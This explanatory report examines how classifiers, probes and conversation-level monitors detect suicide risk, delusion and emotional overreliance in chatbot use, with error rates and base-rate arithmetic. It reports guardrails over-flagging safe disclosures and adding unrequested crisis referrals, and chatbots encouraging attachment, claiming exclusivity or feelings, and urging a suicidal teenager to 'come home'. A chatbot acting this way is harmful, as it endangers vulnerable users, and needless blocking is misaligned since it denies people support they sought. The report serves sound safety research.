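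Both techniques require access to a model's internal calculations. This rules out most companies that build products on another developer's model, and outside researchers who want to test the leading commercial systems. Lu and colleagues call the use of capping in production an open challenge. Anthropic has released a demonstration that shows capped and uncapped replies side by side, but doesn't report in its summary that it uses capping in Claude. OpenAI's announcements about long and sensitive conversations describe better training, classifiers, routing and safety summaries, but don't mention controlling activations.

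## Classifiers that judge single messages

A company that builds on another developer's model usually can't steer the model's internal calculations, but it can use classifiers to check the text that goes in and comes out. Classifiers work with any model, so they can stay in place when the developer replaces the current one. How much they help keep a chatbot within emotional bounds depends on which categories they use and how many of their flags are correct.

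### From a message to a flag

Suppose a user types, "I just want it all to stop." The application passes the message to a classifier, which converts the words into numbers and scores the message from 0 to 1 in each of its categories. The scores might be 0.62 for self-harm, 0.04 for violence and 0.01 for sexual content. The developer has set a threshold for each category. The application flags this message if the self-harm threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. The application can check the chatbot's reply in the same way before the user sees it.

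Lowering the threshold raises recall, because the classifier catches more real cases, but it also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags. Reducing missed cases and false positives at the same time requires a better classifier.

The scores depend on the training examples. The positive examples for the self-harm detector in *OneShield* (2025), a set of guardrails for language models, came from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum about suicidal thoughts, and from logs of conversations with language models. The developers added harmful posts on other subjects and ordinary exchanges from logs of false positives, so that the detector would learn to tell these from self-harm. They trained it on 80% of the examples and kept the rest for checking.

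### Trained classifiers, policy readers and probes

Small trained classifiers are fast and cheap to run. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes one that the Canadian AI institute Mila built to detect chatbot replies that encourage suicide or explain how to do it. The classifier runs on an ordinary computer processor. Changing what such a classifier looks for is slow. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that collecting examples takes time and that a new policy usually requires retraining.

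A language model that reads a written policy can apply a new rule without retraining. A developer who decides that a companion chatbot must not discourage users from seeing friends could add that rule in one sentence. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025 as gpt-oss-safeguard. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), they reason from a policy the developer supplies and then label the text, and the developer can adjust how much reasoning they do. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for policy-reading models, gives them the policy and the required output format separately from the conversation. One format requires the categories that apply and a risk score from 0 to 100.

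This flexibility takes more computing power and time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists the larger model at 117 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, more than 40 times as many as a standard version of BERT, the type of model Mila used. It also writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train on, and for uses where delay matters less than a good explanation. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that cost and delay may rule out running the model constantly.

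Meta's Llama Guard falls between these two types. Developers can give it their own categories, but *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that its training data still come from general-purpose categories. Meta has released a fourth version, but the mental-health studies below tested the third.

A probe reads activations that the chatbot's own model has already calculated. In its simplest form, it makes the same measurement as activation capping but turns the result into a score and leaves the activation unchanged. Like capping, it adds almost no computation or delay, but it requires access to the model's internals, and developers have to build a new one for each model. None of the mental-health studies discussed here tested a probe, so it is unclear how well probes would detect distress or delusion.

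| Type | Cost and delay | How to change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | Low | Collect new examples and usually retrain |
| Language model that reads a policy | High, especially if it reasons first | Edit the policy and test it again |
| Probe | Almost none | Collect new examples and fit a new probe |

Editing a policy is quick, but the effects can be surprising. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with four safety rules set by two trainee clinical psychologists, such as that a reply to someone in crisis must include a recognised crisis resource. A language model answered factual questions about each conversation, and a fixed program applied the rules to the answers. The team later revised the rules and reworded the questions, in part to define acute distress more narrowly, but the system then blocked more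 replies. On 500 prompts about sensitive subjects that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless, blocking rose from 6% to 16%.

The new rules themselves had little effect, changing only one of the 500 outcomes when applied to the old answers. With the reworded questions, the language model more often left it undetermined whether someone was in acute distress, and the system treats an undetermined answer as a sign of danger. Lyu and colleagues could trace the cause because their system records every answer.

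They also asked the same language model to apply the written rules directly. It marked 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis resource, although all 65 already contained one. When they asked it separately whether those 55 replies included a resource, it correctly answered yes for 54. A model can therefore identify the relevant fact and still misapply a clear rule, so a developer needs to test the model's judgements as well as the policy's wording.

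### What the standard categories leave out

General-purpose guardrails mostly look for violence, hate, sexual content, crime and explicit self-harm. The first Llama Guard (2023) had six categories, and *Defensive M2S* (2026) reports that later guardrails added more. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 and NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail has 23. In *OneShield*, the self-harm category covers text that promotes, encourages or depicts suicide, cutting or eating disorders. These lists were designed to catch harmful content and don't normally include flattery, claims of exclusive love or agreement with a delusion.

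A classifier's categories strongly affect what it detects. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation service on simulated messages from people in crisis. It flagged 92% of messages about violence towards others, 70% of those about self-harm and 68% of those about suicide, but only 27% of those about eating disorders, 21% of those showing psychosis and 10% of those about neglect. The low figure for psychosis is unsurprising because the service has no category for it, but a developer that relied on the service to find delusional users would miss about four in five.

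Martin Monperrus and Stenqvist argue in their interview with Frances that missing categories are only part of the problem. A chatbot can avoid every banned phrase and still agree with paranoid beliefs or encourage an attachment that replaces human company. They call these "relational failures, not content failures". Their example is a chatbot that tells a user it understands why he feels everyone is against him, which is kind if his colleagues really are bullying him but may make him worse if he is paranoid.

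They direct this argument at keyword filters, which are cruder than the classifiers described above. A classifier built on a language model can respond to meaning, so a developer could define relational categories and teach it to recognise them. Nguyen and colleagues' work on companion apps suggests this is at least partly feasible. They gave three open models individual turns from donated conversations, with up to five turns on either side for context, and asked whether each turn showed one of their 14 signs of emotional overreliance.

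For 12 of the 14 signs, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard for satisfactory detection. The best detector of exclusivity claims scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Treating the AI as a genuine companion was harder to detect, with a best score of 0.70. Every set-up missed all examples of the two rarest signs, which may also be among the most worrying: compulsive returning and statements that the user didn't need to talk to anyone else.

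The scores would be lower in live use, partly because a live classifier cannot see later turns. The researchers also tested each detector on sets with one positive example for every four negatives, whereas exclusivity claims appeared only 16 times in 12,726 user turns. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 127 false flags on those turns and at most 16 correct ones. The test for exclusivity claims used 320 negative examples, too few to show that the false-positive rate is much below 1%.

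These detectors also look for signs in the user's messages. Enforcing a rule on the chatbot's conduct would require similar work on its replies. Monperrus and Stenqvist are therefore right about the standard categories, but classifiers could detect relational failures. The rest of their objection is about context. A classifier that reads one sentence can't tell whether the user is being bullied or is paranoid, though a supervisor that reads the whole conversation might.

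### The base-rate problem

Even when a classifier has the right categories, most of its flags can be wrong because the conditions it looks for are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a developer checks 1,000,000 users once each, using a classifier with an assumed 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate. At OpenAI's estimated prevalence, the classifier would correctly flag about 630 users and wrongly flag about 9,990, so about 94% of its flags would be wrong.

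- 700 users show real signs (1,000,000 × 0.0007).
- The classifier flags 630 of them (700 × 0.9).
- It also flags 9,993 of the other 999,300 users (999,300 × 0.01).
- Its precision is 630 / (630 + 9,993), or about 6%.

The classifier correctly clears 99% of the 999,300 users without signs of psychosis or mania. But there are more than 1,400 of these users for every real case, so the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the cases it catches. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only 630 of these users, a false-positive rate of about 0.063%.

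| False-positive rate | Real cases flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 0.063% | 630 | 630 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

OpenAI's comparison with screening for a rare disease, in a footnote to its estimates, describes the same problem.

Checking messages one at a time makes false flags a bigger problem. If each harmless message had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a user with no signs of psychosis who sends 50 messages a week would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag that week (1 − 0.99^50). Real errors probably cluster, because the same turn of phrase may cause several, so the true figure would be lower. To keep the weekly rate for such users down to 0.063%, a classifier with independent errors could wrongly flag only about one in 80,000 harmless messages. Repeated checks also help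 detect real cases, since a person who is unwell will often send several messages that the classifier could flag.

A classifier whose flags are right 6% of the time may be good enough if a flag only prompts the chatbot to answer more carefully. That precision would be much too low for contacting someone's family, and it would create an enormous amount of work if a person had to read every flagged conversation.

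### Measured error rates

Published tests suggest that 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate are optimistic assumptions for most guardrails. The first six rows of the table below come from Nelson and colleagues, mostly at the health company Verily, who tested Verily's own filter against two general-purpose ones. The last three rows come from Farinhas and colleagues at the digital health company Sword Health, who compared guardrails at the threshold where each caught 90% of the risky messages.

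| Guardrail | Test messages | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | Verily's simulated messages | 99.0% | 0.8% |
| Verily filter | NVIDIA's collection | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | Verily's simulated messages | 41.9% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | NVIDIA's collection | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | Verily's simulated messages | 75.9% | 24.4% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | NVIDIA's collection | 90.7% | 11.4% |
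| MindGuard 8B | Psychologists acting as patients | 90% | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Psychologists acting as patients | 90% | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Psychologists acting as patients | 90% | 8.4% |

The Verily filter's false-positive rate was about 18 times higher on NVIDIA's messages than on Verily's. One likely reason is that Verily's harmless messages were about matters such as appointments, insurance and test results. Hardly any of these resemble a crisis, so they are a poor test of how the filter would treat someone who is sad but safe. NVIDIA's set contains human-written messages from a category about suicide and self-harm, so its harmless messages are harder to recognise. Some of NVIDIA's messages were also in the training data for its own guardrail, which may inflate that guardrail's results.

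OpenAI's moderation service raised almost no false alarms on Verily's messages but missed more than half of the crises. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found a similar pattern with dangerous medical questions. The service blocked 46% of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The benchmark paper concludes that the service works better as an additional filter than as the main defence.

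The sessions with psychologists are a better test of therapeutic disclosure, in which someone talks about painful experiences without being in immediate danger. Ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled each message as safe or risky. Messages about past trauma or depression could count as safe, as could figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work". General guardrails often treat such messages as statements of present intent. When set to catch 90% of the risky messages, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model also flagged 82% of the safe ones, and the smallest Llama Guard 3 model flagged 71%.

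MindGuard, a classifier trained by Farinhas and colleagues, did much better than either. But only about 42 of the 1,134 test messages were risky. At 90% recall, MindGuard would flag about 38 of those and 34 safe ones. Nearly half its flags would therefore be wrong, even though risky messages were far more common in the test than in ordinary chatbot use. With so few risky messages, the differences between the better guardrails are also uncertain.

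A second check can remove many false alarms. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues added one, which they call a pass-gate, to a classifier. On messages from the NVIDIA collection, it cut the false-positive rate from 10% to 1.6%, while recall fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. Most flags would still be false if few users were at risk. If the developer checked each user once, and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning, precision would rise from about 1% to about 8%.

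Tests on synthetic conversations can be misleading too. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The smallest Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC close to 1.0 on synthetic conversations but 0.695 on human-written ones. Another guardrail, Qwen3Guard, stayed at 0.997, so the drop isn't inevitable.

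*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic evidence. It examines 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. A language model searched the conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed those that the model had flagged but Ash's own message classifier had not. They confirmed 80 of these as real cases. The classifier had caught 456 of the conversations that the model flagged, so even if all 456 were real cases, its recall within the flagged group was at most 85%.

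In 77 of the 80 missed cases, Ash still gave the user crisis resources, because its developers had trained the chatbot itself to respond to risk. A classifier's misses therefore do less damage when the chatbot can handle a crisis without help. A classifier can also improve a weaker chatbot. Farinhas and colleagues simulated crises with the general-purpose model GLM-4.6, which carried on without an adequate safety response in 25.1% of them. Adding warnings from a small version of MindGuard reduced the figure to 7.6%.

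The Ash study also shows the base-rate problem in real data. Psychologists read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which the judge had flagged, and they found signs of risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five of the 594 others. Its false-positive rate was 0.8%, but only 6 of its 11 flags were right. If the judge had the same error rates in a population where 0.15% of people were at risk, about 15% of its flags would be right. Six cases are too few to estimate its recall precisely, and all the users had agreed to share their data, so they may not be typical.

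### Slang, fiction and other languages

A classifier that judges single messages can miss even clear signs of risk when their meaning depends on earlier messages. One Ash user had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the intensity of the urge. Red meant that the user was about to do it. When later messages contained only the code, the classifier did not react, but the chatbot did because it still had access to the user's earlier explanation.

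Shared slang is easier to learn but keeps changing. Nelson and colleagues included terms such as "unalive" and "13'ing" for suicide in about 9% of their crisis messages, but don't report a separate error rate for them. ROOST compares results on two test sets for Mila's guardrail, which checks the chatbot's wording. Precision and recall were nearly perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples, but recall was about 89% on a smaller handmade set of indirect and coded replies. That is still a good result for a model that runs on an ordinary processor.

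Fiction creates the opposite problem, since a message can look alarming but reveal nothing about its writer. Before testing their detectors, Nguyen and colleagues removed all transcripts that consisted only of role-play, and they had to pick out these 41 of 155 by hand. A live classifier on a companion app would have to judge such conversations, and their study does not indicate how many it would wrongly flag.

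There is even less evidence about other languages. Nelson and colleagues studied only English messages, although they expect language models to transfer fairly well. Mila's developers say their method can be adapted to other languages, but multilingual versions are still only planned. Lyu and colleagues' system recognises only American emergency numbers, so using it abroad would require more than translating the questions. It would fail a reply that gave a distressed user in Manchester the correct British number. These English results are a poor guide to how many people the classifier would miss if the chatbot had users all over the world.

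### The harm of false alarms

False alarms affect many people at large scale, even if a single unnecessary hotline number seems harmless. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 1.2 billion users each week, about 12 million people would receive an unneeded intervention weekly.

A woman might tell a chatbot about her daughter's graduation and mention that she tried to kill herself 12 years ago and is glad she lived to see the day. A classifier that reacts to any mention of suicide would flag the message, and she would get a crisis notice instead of congratulations. She may then avoid mentioning the attempt in later conversations.

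Farinhas and colleagues argue that this kind of response can damage trust, make people less willing to confide and reinforce shame. A coding assistant can safely refuse to write malicious software, but refusing to continue a conversation about someone's mental health may be a safety failure because it can cut the person off from support. They didn't measure how many users stopped confiding after a false alarm, so the size of this effect is unknown. If it is substantial, false alarms will also cause missed cases later, because people who have learned to hide their distress give the classifier less to detect.

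Cautious defaults can make unwanted advice almost routine. Of the 500 borderline prompts in Lyu and colleagues' study, 56 passed through the revised system unchanged, while 364 gained a line referring the user to professional help. In a separate set of 81 conversations that the clinicians had labelled as missing no crisis resource, the system required one 48% of the time, compared with 28% for the language model that applied the rules directly. Both methods missed 2 of the 13 real omissions, so the extra caution did not appear to catch more. Shown this drawback, the two clinicians still chose to keep the cautious setting, although the researchers say the system isn't ready for users.

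Even a correct flag can make a reply worse. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* points out that a filter that blocks a message and returns a standard refusal prevents the chatbot from writing a more thoughtful reply. A reply without a hotline number also isn't always bad. Stamatis and colleagues counted three conversations as failures because Ash gave no crisis resources, but the user in one of them left feedback saying that the urge to cut had gone away after the conversation.

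## Detecting risk that builds up over many messages

Imagine that a woman sends a chatbot these messages over six weeks, among hundreds of others:

- Week 1: "Can you give me a curry recipe for one?"
- Week 2: "What's a polite way to leave my choir's group chat?"
- Week 3: "Which of these replies to my sister sounds kinder? You pick, you know what I'm like."
- Week 5: "Will you still remember me after the next update?"
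- Week 6: "Help me ask my manager for permanent night shifts. It's quieter and nobody bothers me."

Each message is ordinary, but together they suggest that she is withdrawing from other people and letting the chatbot make her decisions. They could also come from someone who has moved out of a shared flat, dislikes the new choir director and wants the higher pay. A detector has to connect messages sent weeks apart, and even then the pattern may not indicate any risk.

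Earlier messages can also give a later one a much more urgent meaning. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-year-old boy who had confided suicidal thoughts to a Character.AI chatbot playing a romantic character. He asked it, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" The chatbot urged him to come home, and he died by suicide. His question contains no word that a filter would normally look for.

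### Rereading, scoring and summarising

A detector can reread the whole conversation every time the user writes. It can also score each message separately and keep a running total, or read each new message alongside a short summary of earlier signs of risk.

The number of tokens these designs process grows at very different rates as a conversation gets longer. Suppose that each exchange (one message and its reply) is 200 tokens long and a summary is 300. Rereading the whole conversation takes 200 tokens after the first exchange, 400 after the second and so on, for a total of 200 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n exchanges. A running score takes 200n tokens, and a summary takes 500n, not counting the work of rewriting it.

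| Exchanges in the conversation | Tokens read when rereading everything | Tokens read for a running score | Tokens read with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1,010,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,100,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |

When a conversation becomes ten times as long, rereading takes about 100 times as much computation, while the other designs take ten times as much. The difference hardly matters for short conversations. Developers can reduce the computation by storing calculations from earlier text. They can also check only every tenth exchange, although a warning may come nine exchanges late.

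A running score is cheap, but it needs a way to forget. One simple rule is:

new total = 0.9 × old total + score of the latest message

Suppose the alarm threshold is 1.5. If every message scores 0.2, the total passes the threshold at the fourteenth message. A single message scoring 0.9 in an otherwise ordinary conversation doesn't reach it. Without the decay factor of 0.9, the total would never fall, and a user whose messages scored a harmless 0.05 would set off the alarm after 30 of them. With the decay factor, a message loses 99.5% of its influence over the next 50 messages, so the total can't connect remarks made weeks apart.

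A running score also depends on each message looking at least slightly suspicious. Most of the woman's messages would score close to zero, and so would their total. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* partly avoids this problem by scoring changes across the session, such as how far the conversation has moved from its original subject and whether the chatbot has become more willing to comply. But that system mainly looks for deliberate misuse, and a lonely user may never change the subject.

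A summary can preserve the facts needed to understand a later message, but only if they seemed relevant when the model wrote the summary. In week two, the model had no reason to note a choir. Of these designs, only rereading lets the model recognise later that an old message was important. In this woman's case, the model would need access to six weeks of separate conversations.

Park and colleagues designed GAUGE to score risk with almost no extra computation. A chatbot already calculates probabilities for all the words it might choose next. GAUGE looks up the probabilities of emotional words and compares them with a pattern learned from harmful dialogues. This adds only 2–3% to the running time, but the accuracy is poor. The best version has an AUROC of 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, although Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.59 on the same test. A sympathetic reply such as "I understand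 why you feel hopeless" can raise the score because it contains a negative word. GAUGE also tracks emotional direction only within a single reply, and the researchers didn't test whether combining its scores over a conversation would reveal a gradual change.

### How soon a detector reacts

Areias and colleagues tested a detector that rereads all the earlier turns with each new message. They simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot, averaging about 14 turns, and psychologists marked where a risk of self-harm or violence appeared. The detector flagged 92% of the 264 risky conversations at some point, but it recognised only 57% of the individual risky turns. The timing of the first flag is very important because someone may be in danger.

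| Detector's first flag, compared with the psychologists' | Risky conversations |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 |
| At the same turn | 146 |
| One turn later | 37 |
| Two or more turns later | 55 |
| Never | 21 |

The detector was therefore at least two turns late, or missed the risk, in 29% of these conversations. Part of the delay is because the researchers counted the risk as starting at the first turn that any psychologist marked, even if the others marked it later or not at all. In a quarter of the conversations that more than one psychologist considered risky, their first marks were more than one turn apart.

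False alarms also build up during a conversation. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of safe turns but 15% of safe conversations. Its accuracy did not fall significantly in longer conversations, but only 47 of the 400 it checked had 19 turns or more. Those 47 are too few to show how it would perform after several hundred turns.

### SHIELD

Areias and colleagues looked for acute danger. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, wanted to catch unhealthy relationships with companion chatbots before they reached that point. Their system, SHIELD, is an ordinary language model with special instructions to supervise the companion. It reads an exchange and either lets the reply through or adds a warning for the user. The instructions cover five dimensions:

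- emotional over-attachment, such as a companion claiming to be irreplaceable
- violations of consent and personal boundaries
- role-play involving abuse, coercion or crime
- manipulation that prolongs the conversation, such as guilt
- encouragement to withdraw from other people

The researchers used several language models to write 100 test prompts, 18 for each dimension and ten harmless technical questions. They gave the prompts to five chatbots and obtained 498 usable replies. One of the researchers, with experience as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the replies concerning. SHIELD flagged 38 of those 64 (59.4% recall) and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate replies (5.1%).

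Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced concerning content from 12.9% of replies to 5.2%. This is another way of reporting recall, because the 5.2% is the 26 concerning replies that SHIELD missed. They count every flagged reply as harmless once a warning is attached. No real users took part, so the experiment can't show whether someone would pay attention to a warning about a companion they love.

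A larger problem is that SHIELD is meant to recognise relationships that become unhealthy over weeks, but every test consisted of one prompt and one reply, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Concerning replies are also likely to be rarer in real use than in tests whose prompts were designed to cause trouble. If one reply in 100 were concerning and SHIELD's error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

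SHIELD's recall depended heavily on its instructions. It was 59.4% when they defined each dimension in detail and 29.7% when they only named the dimensions, although the shorter version also raised fewer false alarms. As the supervising model, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 45% of the concerning replies, while Llama Guard 4, which was made for safety classification, caught none. Developers can't assume that a general safety model will detect possessiveness just because the instructions mention it.

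### From overreliance to harm

Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 donated conversations from Character.AI and Replika. Overreliance behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' turns, and harm was visible in 10.5% of the conversations. Someone sampling individual messages would mostly see ordinary chat, even in many of the conversations that later proved harmful.

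Overreliance behaviours were also very unevenly distributed. Among the 72 conversations that contained any, the typical one had four turns with these behaviours. Five conversations accounted for 61% of all such turns, and one of them had 294. This makes it difficult to choose a threshold for an alarm. One based on the number of such turns would mainly flag people who talk a lot, while one based on their share would treat one such turn in a four-turn chat the same as 100 in a 400-turn chat.

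Language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily, but the best configuration (the combination of model and prompting method) differed from one behaviour to another. The researchers also picked the best configuration for each behaviour using the same examples on which they report its score. A developer that chose one configuration in advance for all 14 would probably do worse. Three of the best-detected behaviours appeared in only two to four conversations each, so a detector that recognises how those few people express themselves may not recognise the same behaviour in anyone else.

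Even a perfect detector of these behaviours would be a poor detector of harm. Suppose that all 12 harmful conversations contained at least one of the behaviours. An alarm that went off at any single behaviour would flag 72 conversations, and 12 of them would be harmful:

12 / 72 ≈ 17%

At least five out of six alarms would therefore be for conversations with no harm visible in the transcript. The share of correct alarms would normally be even lower if some harmful conversations contained none of the behaviours, or if the detector made mistakes. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct, because a transcript may not show all the harm.

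The harms also vary in seriousness. They include anger at a chatbot's clumsy reply and a user's despair about having nobody else to talk to. Dependency was one of the most common harms, and it overlaps with the overreliance behaviours, so some of the link between overreliance and harm comes from how the two are defined.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a system should react to behaviours that recur and combine, not to isolated ones. The study doesn't test a rule of this kind. As an invented example, suppose an alarm required both dependence and distress, and flagged 20 conversations, including eight of the 12 harmful ones. Its flags would be correct 40% of the time, but it would miss a third of the harmful conversations. Twelve harmful conversations would also be too few to choose a rule reliably.

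The donated conversations contain little evidence about slow change. Only 63 participants' histories had usable dates, and half of those covered no more than about two and a half hours. Developers might detect compulsive use better from when people use the chatbot than from what they write. Usage logs would record someone opening the app 30 times a night, even if that person never mentioned it.

### Following the chatbot's behaviour

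In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft looked only at what the chatbot writes, because a developer can observe and change the chatbot's conduct but can't observe harm in a user's life. They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. Four are claims by the chatbot that it is conscious, has emotions, has a body or has lived a human life. The other four are encouraging attachment, presenting itself as better than human company, promising unconditional agreement and encouraging the user to violate someone's privacy.

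Asking a language model about each behaviour three times and taking the majority answer would require 24 calls for every reply. The researchers reduced this with a cascade:

1. An embedding model converts the reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning.
2. A simple statistical formula for each behaviour calculates how likely the reply is to contain it.
3. The language model checks only the behaviours that this first step considers likely.
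4. The system flags a behaviour if both steps agree.

In a random sample of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use, the cascade avoided 97.1% of the calls to the language model, leaving fewer than one per reply on average. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of replies, so this kind of monitoring could cover very long conversations. In a test against human labels, the cascade had an average precision of 86% and a recall of 76%, about as good as using the language model for everything.

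Detection is harder on companion apps. When the researchers checked a sample of flags on real Replika conversations, precision was about 76%, with a wide margin of error. The language model, used alone, flagged Replika as pretending to have a body in 26.7% of its replies. Most of those replies contained stage directions common in role-play, such as a hug described between asterisks. Whether a virtual hug counts as a false claim to have a body depends partly on the definition, which a company would want to settle before acting on a quarter of its chatbot's replies.

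Akpinar and colleagues looked for build-up by applying the cascade to 705 conversations from DelusionEval, the collection of real transcripts that Moore and colleagues had used to study drift. If the chatbot had just encouraged attachment, it was 7.3 times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. If it had just claimed to have emotions, it was 3.6 times as likely as usual to repeat the claim. Different behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply.

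This clustering makes combining flags worthwhile, but it doesn't prove escalation. Suppose half the replies are possessive in one conversation out of ten, and none are in the other nine. If the conversations are equally long, 5% of all replies are possessive, but a reply that follows a possessive one has a 50% chance of being possessive too, ten times the overall rate. The clustering would be this strong even if possessive replies were no more common at the end of a conversation than at the beginning. The researchers also stress that they have not yet shown which patterns lead to harm.

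The pattern over time also varies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that concerning chatbot behaviour generally increased as simulated conversations went on, and did so earlier and more sharply when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or have their experiences glorified. The researchers sorted the conversations into four groups: those where risk stayed low, those where it rose gradually, those where it jumped after the first turn and stayed high, and those where it rose and then fell.

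A good detector would need to measure both the level of risk and its direction. If it checked only whether risk was rising, it could miss a chatbot that has been possessive since its second reply. Responding only to a high level would make it react late to a gradual rise, and it might interrupt a conversation that was about to recover without help. To avoid such interruptions, it might also need to wait a little when the risk isn't acute.

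Monitoring only the chatbot would also miss some users who need attention. If the chatbot gave the woman with the choir polite, practical answers, none of the eight behaviours would appear, however isolated she became. This may be acceptable to a developer that sees its responsibility as controlling the chatbot's conduct, but not to one that wants to notice when someone is in trouble.

### Safety summaries

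The man in the earlier example couldn't see a way forward on Monday and wanted a note about his dog on Thursday. If he had started a new conversation on Thursday, a detector that reread all of it would still have found nothing about Monday. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 for cases like this.

A model trained to reason about safety writes a short factual note when a conversation contains something that may matter later. In this case, it might record that the user said he couldn't see a way forward. ChatGPT can then use the note to recognise what the request about the dog might mean, and answer with more care. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern, and doesn't intend them for personalisation or long-term memory. Mental-health experts helped OpenAI decide when to create a note, how much earlier conversation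 might be relevant, and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

OpenAI tested the May update, which also included new training, on difficult conversations in which the risk became clear over time. The table shows how much the rate of safe replies increased.

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

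These are relative improvements, and the announcement doesn't include the absolute rates, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails to reply safely. A 39% improvement would bring the rate of safe replies to 42% if it had been 30% before the update, or to 97% if it had been 70%. ChatGPT was also trained to use earlier context more carefully, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the notes.

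OpenAI also evaluated the notes more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factuality. An average of 4.34 could mean that a third of the notes were perfect and the rest had small flaws or, if the lowest score was 1, that five-sixths were perfect and one-sixth were completely wrong. The second case would be far more serious, because a false note can affect several later conversations.

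In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This is good evidence that the system doesn't make ChatGPT worse for most people, but we can learn little from it about the few whose notes are wrong.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They don't cover emotional dependence or delusions, although OpenAI has had a test for emotional reliance since October 2025. The company says it may extend similar methods to biology and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention dependence or delusions. A statement about suicide is a specific fact that can fit into a short note and may matter most over the following days. Dependence would be difficult to cover this way because it appears as a change over months, so a note about it would have to last much longer and describe much more of a person's life.

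### The cost to privacy

A record of someone's moods, friendships and beliefs over months is a psychological profile, whatever its purpose. Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring for safety could become surveillance, particularly if a company kept the signals permanently or used them to increase engagement. For example, a company that can identify which users find it hardest to leave its companion app could use that to protect them or to sell them a subscription.

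Such profiles form easily in ChatGPT's ordinary memory feature. *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a study of 2,050 memory entries, most of which the chatbot had initiated. *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Dupré's report on what appears to be the same study, which found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries on its own and that 52% contained psychological insights about the user. OpenAI keeps safety summaries separate from this feature, but many users may struggle to tell which one influenced a reply.

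Mistakes in a lasting record can also affect later replies. Suppose a crime novelist asks how her character might threaten a colleague, and the model wrongly notes that she wants to hurt someone at work. A few days later she asks what time the offices in her building usually empty, and the chatbot gives a guarded answer. If the system had judged each message separately, the false alarm would have affected only the first reply. She can't correct the note because she doesn't know it exists.

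OpenAI's limits on scope, time and use reduce these dangers and are stricter than the rules for ordinary memory. But in its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps the notes or whether users can see or correct them. One reason to hide some notes is that showing them could teach someone planning violence what to avoid saying. That reason is much weaker for self-harm, where a user who could read the note might explain that he had been quoting a song.

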